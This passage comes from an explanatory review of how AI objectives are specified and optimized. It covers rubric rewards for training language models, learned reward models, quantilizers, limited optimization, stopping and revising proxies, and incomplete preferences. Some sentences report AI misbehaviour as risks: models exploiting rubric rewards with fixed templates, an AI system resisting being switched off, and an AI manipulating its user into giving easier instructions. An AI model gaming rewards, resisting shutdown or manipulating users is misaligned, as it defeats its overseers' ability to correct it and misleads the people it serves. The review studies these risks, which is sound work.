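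Judges' mistakes are a third cause. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In 36% of the mistakes they classified, a criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. This is a particular concern for grouping, which turns many simple criteria into a few compound ones, because a judge that overlooks a missing part would again let an answer make up for failing one part by meeting others.

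### Other ways to combine criteria

Some criteria matter only if others hold. Citing evidence, for example, deserves little credit if the facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent these relations in a directed graph, with arrows from each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it, much as a CP-net has arrows from parents to children. If the judge gives a criterion a score of p, and its single prerequisite holds with probability q, the criterion counts as

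p × [q + (1 − q)λ],

where λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. For a strong prerequisite, λ is 0.2. An answer with a score of 0.9 for citing evidence keeps 0.83 if its facts have a 90% chance of being right, but only 0.25 if they have a 10% chance.

Across medical, writing and legal benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 72.6 after training with this method, compared with 66.4 after training with the plain sum. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averages were 73.9 and 66.6. The placement of the arrows mattered. On the medical benchmark, the plain sum scored 56.7, the correct graph 62.9, and a graph with the same number of randomly placed arrows 55.8. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the new method's answer in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties.

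Lv and colleagues also tried writing each prerequisite into the criteria that depend on it and then using a plain sum. Averaged over both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, about half the gain from the graph, which scored 73.3. A language model still had to identify the dependencies first. Two human annotators checked a sample of 180 dependencies and judged 91.7% of them valid, but they did not check how many the model had missed. Among criteria with prerequisites, 70% had just one, which is mild evidence that dependencies in rubrics are sparse.

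Another approach puts essential criteria ahead of the rest. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images. The model gets zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, which matches the instruction that omitting something essential invalidates an answer. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum. Across 15 benchmarks, the average score was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with rewards that only check the final answer. However, the method also changes how the judge works and rescales its scores, and Yu and colleagues do not compare it with a plain sum, so the gain cannot be attributed to the zero-reward rule. *V-Rubrics* (2026) similarly gives partial credit for good features but cancels it if a serious mistake is confirmed.

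Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, keep the sum and correct a different fault. Their judges give continuous scores, and answers that meet a criterion score higher on average than answers that don't, by a gap that varies between criteria. If this gap is 20 points for one criterion and 5 for another, the first has four times the influence even when their weights are equal. But equalizing the gaps made the rankings less accurate. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because enlarging a small gap also enlarges the noise around it.

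Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores to a range calculated from each group of answers. A model trained this way scored 52.24 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.83 when trained on raw scores and 43.32 without either kind of training. But in their ranking tests, the correct ranking orders answers by how many criteria they meet. The tests therefore measure how well a reward reproduces an equally weighted sum, not whether that sum reflects what people want.

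*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also keeps the sum, but leaves out randomly chosen criteria at every training step to make it harder for a model to exploit the reward with a fixed template. If the criteria have equal weights and the same number is left out each time, an answer's average reward over all possible selections equals its score on the full rubric. The reward becomes less predictable, but a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another.

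| Study | Structure | Compared with | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Groups of criteria that must hold together | Plain sum | +8.9 (appropriateness) |
| Lv and colleagues | Credit reduced when a prerequisite is doubtful | Plain sum | +6.2 and +7.3 |
| Lv and colleagues | Credit removed when a prerequisite fails | Plain sum | −2.4 and −2.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | Essential criteria first, then a sum | Checking the final answer | +0.8 to +1.7 |
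| Fan and colleagues | Sum of limited scores | Sum of raw scores | +6.4 |

The gains come from different models and tests, so comparing their sizes does not show which structure is best. Only the first row reports performance on criteria chosen to reveal what the usual score misses.

### When partial credit helps

The third row of the table shows that a stricter structure can be worse than a sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that when judges make mistakes, removing all credit from an answer that fails a prerequisite also discards credit the answer deserved. Strict rewards can also slow learning, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question. When the developers of ProRubric merged all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Appropriateness was as high as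 with several groups, but coverage was 1.5 points lower.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines this tradeoff with a rubric of only two constraints on an answer, such as starting with a verb. It compares giving half a point for each constraint met with giving one point only if the answer meets both. Suppose a model meets the first constraint 80% of the time and the second 2% of the time, independently. With the all-or-nothing reward, about 88% of groups of eight answers contain no success and so provide no information. With partial credit, about 83% of groups contain differences on the easy constraint, but only 15% contain any on the hard one. The model gets far more feedback with partial credit, but most of it is about the constraint it already tends to meet.

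In Shang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, partial credit sometimes taught the model only the easier of two constraints, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the model initially met each constraint about as often as the other, both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that mediocre answers can delay progress arbitrarily long. But the starting probabilities alone do not determine which reward works better, because in some of their other experiments partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

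*AdvancedIF* (2025) compares the same two rewards on longer lists of instructions. Training with the all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for the fraction of criteria met and 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two. The researchers point out that instruction-following benchmarks also tend to require every criterion to be met, so the all-or-nothing reward was closer to the test. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) notes that both kinds of score have problems as training rewards.

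A sum is a better choice when each item has value by itself. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, the smaller model scored 62.9 after training on the sum and 61.1 after training with ProRubric. Answers that list more relevant methods are better by that standard, so including one method can reasonably make up for omitting another.

Detailed rewards can also improve safety. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train models that use software tools. The reward is mainly a weighted average of scores for the models' choice of tools, the inputs they give those tools, the safety of their replies and their helpfulness. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward reduced its average risk on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while two simpler rewards based on yes/no judgements of the whole response reduced it to 24.2% and 26.0%. The model's score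 for using tools correctly fell from 83.7 to 79.5. However, good behaviour cannot fully make up for bad behaviour under this reward, because breaking a strict rule triggers a penalty for the whole category. Loye and colleagues do not test the average without these rules.

Developers can change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite work on models that almost never produce a fully correct answer at the start. For these models, giving partial credit first and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout. The summed partial credit gave the models something to learn from early on, and the switch ended the reward for answers that were only partly right.

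## Can richer objectives, weaker optimization or repeated questioning avoid the loss?

Rubrics have a simple structure partly because people have to write them as lists. Developers can instead train a neural network on examples of people's choices and use it to score outcomes. Such a reward model can represent any interaction, including the one between treatment and consent, even if nobody names it in advance.

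### Learned reward models

The usual method shows people pairs of outcomes, asks which is better, and fits a score r so that the probability of choosing a over b is

1 / (1 + e^−[r(a) − r(b)]).

The formula gives a 73% chance of choosing the better outcome when the two differ by 1 point, and a 95% chance when they differ by 3. It makes strong assumptions however flexible the network is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it gives each outcome a single number and treats people's mistakes as random noise, although real mistakes are often systematic. For example, people's choices depend on how a question is framed.

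The formula also treats agreement as importance. Suppose 95% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and 60% prefer an answer that recommends surgery over one that recommends medication. The fitted differences are 2.9 points for spelling and 0.4 for surgery. The model therefore gives spelling about seven times as much weight, even if everyone cares far more about the surgery but disagrees about it.

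The same choices can also fit many different utility functions. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may prefer apples, or may value exactly this sequence of purchases and nothing else. A developer who drops explicit structure has to rely on whatever patterns the network tends to learn, which are harder to inspect than a list of weights. The network also needs examples of the interactions that matter. If three features each appear independently in 1% of care plans, all three appear together in only one plan in a million.

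*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers some indirect evidence on how much flexible scoring helps. When a language model judged each answer as a whole instead of adding up scores on separate criteria, the trained model recovered nearly 40% of the loss in appropriateness. The judge could account for any interaction between criteria that it detected, so the rest of the loss must have other causes, such as missing criteria or interactions the judge missed.

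Reward models do not make exact optimization easier. A small network can represent any set of pairwise interactions, so finding its highest score is at least as hard as maximizing those interactions directly. Developers instead train a model gradually towards higher scores, with no guarantee of how close it gets to the maximum.

The hardness results therefore no longer determine which objectives developers can use, but two practical limits remain. The score must require little enough computation that developers can calculate it repeatedly during training, and people still have to supply the information. The lower bound that Marklund and colleagues prove on this information also covers neural networks fitted to choices, because a choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit, whatever model the developer uses.

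An inexact search doesn't protect people from a bad objective either. Every small step that raises the score moves money from beds to nurses, so even a crude search eventually leaves the clinic with no beds.

### Curving the scores before adding them

A more modest change is to keep a separate score for each objective but make it harder for a gain on one to outweigh a serious loss on another. The extreme version, maximin, judges an outcome only by its lowest score. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, test softer versions. Their most successful one adds up transformed scores f(x), where

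f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise.

A gain of 10 then counts as 2.4, and a loss of 3 counts as −19.1. An action with both effects scores −16.7, which is worse than doing nothing, whereas a plain sum would score it 7.

They tested these functions in four small simulated worlds, where a program had to complete a task without causing damage. In one, it carried bottles that broke if dropped. In another, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, it had to push a box out of the way without trapping it in a corner. They compared the results with a plain sum and with a threshold method, which secures an acceptable level of safety before pursuing the task. These are the average scores during learning, on a scale that penalizes damage heavily:

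| World | Plain sum | Soft maximin | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| Doors | −0.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Sokoban | −15.0 | −10.3 | 10.8 |

After learning, the best of the new functions performed about as well as the threshold method. The results also depended heavily on the units of the scores. Multiplying the safety score by ten raised soft maximin's result in Sokoban from −10.3 to 10.9. With breakable bottles, the same change lowered soft maximin from 6.5 to 4.4 and raised the plain sum from 1.5 to 5.6. So someone still has to decide how much a unit of safety is worth.

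Soft maximin is also a sum of terms that each depend on one objective. It can reduce how much a gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another, but it can't score treatment as good when a patient consents and bad when a patient refuses.

### Choosing under several possible utility functions

Sometimes an analyst knows the right formula but not the right numbers. Instead of guessing, the analyst can keep a set U of possible utility functions. The maximum regret of an option x is the most that choosing it could lose:

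MR(x) = max [u(x′) − u(x)],

where the maximum covers every function u in U and every feasible alternative x′. Minimax regret selects the option whose maximum regret is lowest.

Take the three drugs that score 10 for pain relief and 0 for alertness, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. Suppose the weight on pain relief could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, with the remainder on alertness:

| Drug | Utility at 0.3 | Utility at 0.5 | Utility at 0.7 | Maximum regret |
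|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Second | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Minimax regret selects the third drug, although no single pair of weights would. The analyst can do better by asking whether pain relief matters at least as much as alertness. If the patient says yes, only the weights of 0.5 and 0.7 remain. The first drug is best under both, so its maximum regret is zero and the analyst doesn't need to ask for the exact weight.

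*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) applies this method to utility functions that are sums of overlapping terms. The program finds the option with the lowest maximum regret, then finds the alternative and utility function that would make that choice look worst. It asks about whichever number could reduce this regret most. Most questions concern a few attributes at a time, like the local questions described earlier.

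The program was tested on simulated customers in the car-rental problem and on a database of 186 apartments. For cars, maximum regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions with every strategy except the one limited to comparisons of small groups of attributes. Such comparisons helped most in the first ten or so questions. Only strategies that also included questions about complete outcomes reduced regret to zero. Recalculating the recommendation took about a second.

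These are good results for uncertainty about the numbers, but Braziunas and Boutilier take the structure as given and leave tests with people to future work. If the structure is wrong, the calculated maximum regret can be lower than the actual loss. Suppose the patient needs both pain relief and alertness, so a drug's true worth is its lower score plus a tenth of its score for pain relief. The three drugs are then worth 1, 0 and 4.4. The patient would truthfully say that the first drug is better than the second, and the analyst might infer that pain relief deserves at least half the weight. The program would then recommend the first drug and report a maximum regret of zero, although the third drug is worth 3.4 points more to the patient.

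An analyst could include functions with different structures in the set, which would protect the patient if one of them were close to the truth. But a set that covered every possible interaction would bring back the original problem of having to ask about every outcome.

### Optimizing less

Another approach accepts that the objective is wrong and limits how hard the optimizer pursues it. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution of options, such as the actions people ordinarily take. It ranks these options by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause.

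A quantilizer works well when the proxy is wrong only in rare cases. In the town with 20 equally valuable projects, the proxy leaves out the tax for building them all, so a maximizer builds everything. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of random combinations builds an average of 15.7 projects, compared with 10 for a purely random choice, and has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of building all 20.

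A quantilizer works badly when the proxy is wrong throughout the top fraction it picks from. In the clinic, the 10% of random budgets that score highest on the proxy treat an average of 0.5 patients, while a random budget treats an average of 2.5. A quantilizer is also unlikely to take actions that are very rare in its base distribution. If that distribution has a one in a million chance of producing a cure, picking from the top 1% raises the chance to at most one in 10,000.

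Marklund and colleagues study a smoother limit. Their optimizer chooses probabilities P for the policies that maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ is a starting distribution over policies, the KL term measures how far P has moved from it, and λ is the strength of optimization. The result multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × its proxy reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

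Suppose 60% of patients would agree to treatment, and the proxy is the share of patients treated. Treating nobody is worth 0, asking first is worth 6, and treating everyone is worth 2. If the three policies start out equally likely, the expected worth changes as follows:

| Strength of optimization, λ | Expected worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 2.46 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 |

Weak optimization helps because policies that treat more patients are better on average, but strong optimization leads to treating everyone. Marklund and colleagues call their general result Goldilocks' Law. No matter how little information a proxy is allowed to contain about people's preferences, some proxy, optimized to the right degree, does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The result requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true worth.

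The theorem gives no method for finding the right proxy or strength, and the gain may be small. In the example, the best setting gains about 0.3 points, while asking first would gain 3.3. Training on rubrics showed a similar tradeoff, since the KL penalty that best preserved appropriateness also prevented most of the learning.

Developers can also stop optimization once it begins to do harm. Neth describes a version that requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, and cites a similar proposal for reinforcement learning by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content-recommendation example, true utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls. The designers get the best feasible result if they stop at the peak, but if they notice the decline only when revenue and engagement have each reached 7, utility is already back at 16.

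Neth gives several reasons why designers might not stop a system in time. Harm can be delayed or hard to measure, and true utility can fall because of something unrelated, such as a natural disaster. Laws or institutions may also require people to continue, and an AI system might resist being switched off. Even so, Neth thinks it is arguably easier to ensure that a system can be switched off than to write the best proxy for every situation.

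### Changing the objective along the way

Stopping avoids further harm but does not make the objective any better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do more by revising the proxy repeatedly. At each stage, the person works out how much utility each attribute would add per unit of resources. They call this the attribute's sensitivity and define it as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is true utility, C is the cost function and sᵢ is the level of attribute i. The new proxy covers only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the optimizer must keep all the others fixed.

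In the content example, where cost depends on the sum of the attributes' squares, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), which is highest for the attributes with the lowest levels. Two revisions are enough to reach the best feasible state:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Trade off revenue and diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
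| Trade off engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best state if true utility is concave, the cost function is convex, both are smooth, and the compactness condition from their earlier theorem holds. They also consider an optimizer that can change the other attributes but doesn't waste resources. Utility then improves if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest current sensitivity and the person updates it often enough to keep up with the changes. If the optimizer might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

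Neth objects that the converging procedure assumes away the reason for using a proxy. The designers left well-being out because it was extremely hard to measure, but the second revision trades it off against engagement. Calculating sensitivities also requires knowing true utility, and an optimizer can't easily hold constant something that nobody can measure.

A defender could reply that the person never has to describe the whole utility function. At each stage, they only need to say which attribute matters most per unit of resources, which matters least, and how to trade one off against the other. This makes the questions easier, but it doesn't help with an attribute that nobody can measure.

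The guarantee also does not extend to yes/no attributes that interact strongly. Suppose a scanner, its operator and its software each subtract one point from a plan's value, but having all three adds 13. If a plan starts with none of them, adding only one or two makes it worse. A person who started there and revised the objective two attributes at a time would never find the best plan, which includes all three and is worth 10.

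Asking questions after the optimizer has learned about its environment can still greatly reduce how many it needs. The bound that Marklund and colleagues derive applies to an objective that people fix beforehand. In the earlier example, where 1% of outcomes were safe, such an objective needed at least 2.3 million bits. If the optimizer first found out which outcomes it could attain, and then asked about them one at a time, it would need about 100 questions on average to find a safe one. Marklund and colleagues suggest such continued learning as a remedy, but leave open when it would prevent catastrophe.

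This approach depends on people being able to judge an outcome from its description before the optimizer acts. It also gives the optimizer an incentive to influence their answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an AI system that adds up its rewards over time, with each reward depending on its instructions at that moment. It would benefit from persuading its user to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. To remove this incentive, they suggest building systems that rank results only when they occur under the same sequence of instructions.

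### Options that no single scale can rank

A utility function assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. It therefore can't represent a system with gaps in its preferences, which are pairs of options that the system neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences have such gaps too, and cite experiments that found them. In their example, a person chooses between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may think neither option is better without regarding them as equally good.

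If the two options were equal, an extra £500 a year in the second country would make moving there the better choice. But someone torn between freedom and security would probably still be torn, which suggests that the options were not equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. Others reply that the person may not know which option is better. John Broome has argued instead that "better" is vague in such cases and has no sharp boundary.

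Under each of these explanations, an optimizer can represent the gaps with a set of utility functions and treat one option as better only if every function agrees. With the three possible weights in the drug example, no drug counts as better than another. But the explanations differ in what further questions can achieve. If the patient has a definite weight in mind, more questions can reveal it. If the drugs are on a par, there is no correct weight to discover, and the patient's answer may be a decision rather than a report of an existing preference. Minimax regret would still select the third drug, but the patient might reasonably want to make the choice themselves.

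The main argument against gaps in rational preferences is that such gaps would leave people open to exploitation. Suppose someone has a job in the second country with the extra £500, and has no preference between this job and one in the democracy. They might swap their job for the one in the democracy, then swap that for their original job without the £500, and end up worse off. Johan Gustafsson uses an argument of this kind to defend complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite replies by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, who point out that people can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. This works, but it requires remembering past options, so an optimizer has more information to track.

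Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a utility function represents what someone prefers but not why. They think preferences come from reasons and from concepts such as honesty and health, which people combine differently in different situations. A defender of utility functions can reply that the description of an outcome can include anything that matters. Neth, for example, allows the true utility function to cover fairness and justice. But this flexibility makes the function harder to specify and maximize. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that any other representation faces the same trade-off between flexibility and ease of use, and that a useful one must be compact.

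One proposal is to align an AI system with standards for its particular role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Within a narrow role, people are often willing to put their values on one scale, so a simple objective may be adequate. In the care plan example, one such standard could be that nobody may treat a patient who refuses. If this rule were added to a sum with positive weights on treatment, consent and companionship, the optimizer would choose the right plan for every patient. However, somebody would have to recognize the need for the rule, and a role with many standards would need a way to resolve conflicts between them.

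### Inferring values that nobody has expressed

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more hopeful about learning what people value. We can be confident a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, even if we have never seen them near one, because we know they value their health and scorpions are dangerous. People value many things because they lead to other things they value, so an AI system that understood these connections could infer values that nobody had expressed, including attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened.

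In its simplest form, the proposed calculation is equivalent to

V(o) = r(o) + Σₓ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)],

where r(o) is the value of an outcome o in itself, and the sum covers the other outcomes x that it affects. The probabilities represent the person's own beliefs. Suppose someone regards catching flu as 50 points worse than avoiding it, and believes that a vaccine reduces the risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth 50 × 0.06 = 3 points as a means, or 2 points if the injection itself costs 1.

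A record of choices might show that a person gets vaccinated but not why. Without the reason, an optimizer could treat vaccination as valuable in itself and continue to pursue it after the vaccine stopped working.

If a few basic values and a good model of the world determine what people think of most outcomes, people may need to answer far fewer questions than Marklund and colleagues' bound implies. The bound assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. But the basic values can still interact. In Bacchus and Grove's example, an event that brings someone both health and wealth is worth 5 points, but adding up its separate effects gives only 3, unless having both counts as a further outcome with its own value. Knowing why people want treatment also isn't enough to tell that treating them without consent would be wrong.

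The person's beliefs may also be false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they think it hardly affects their health, and leaves open whether an AI system should help them smoke.
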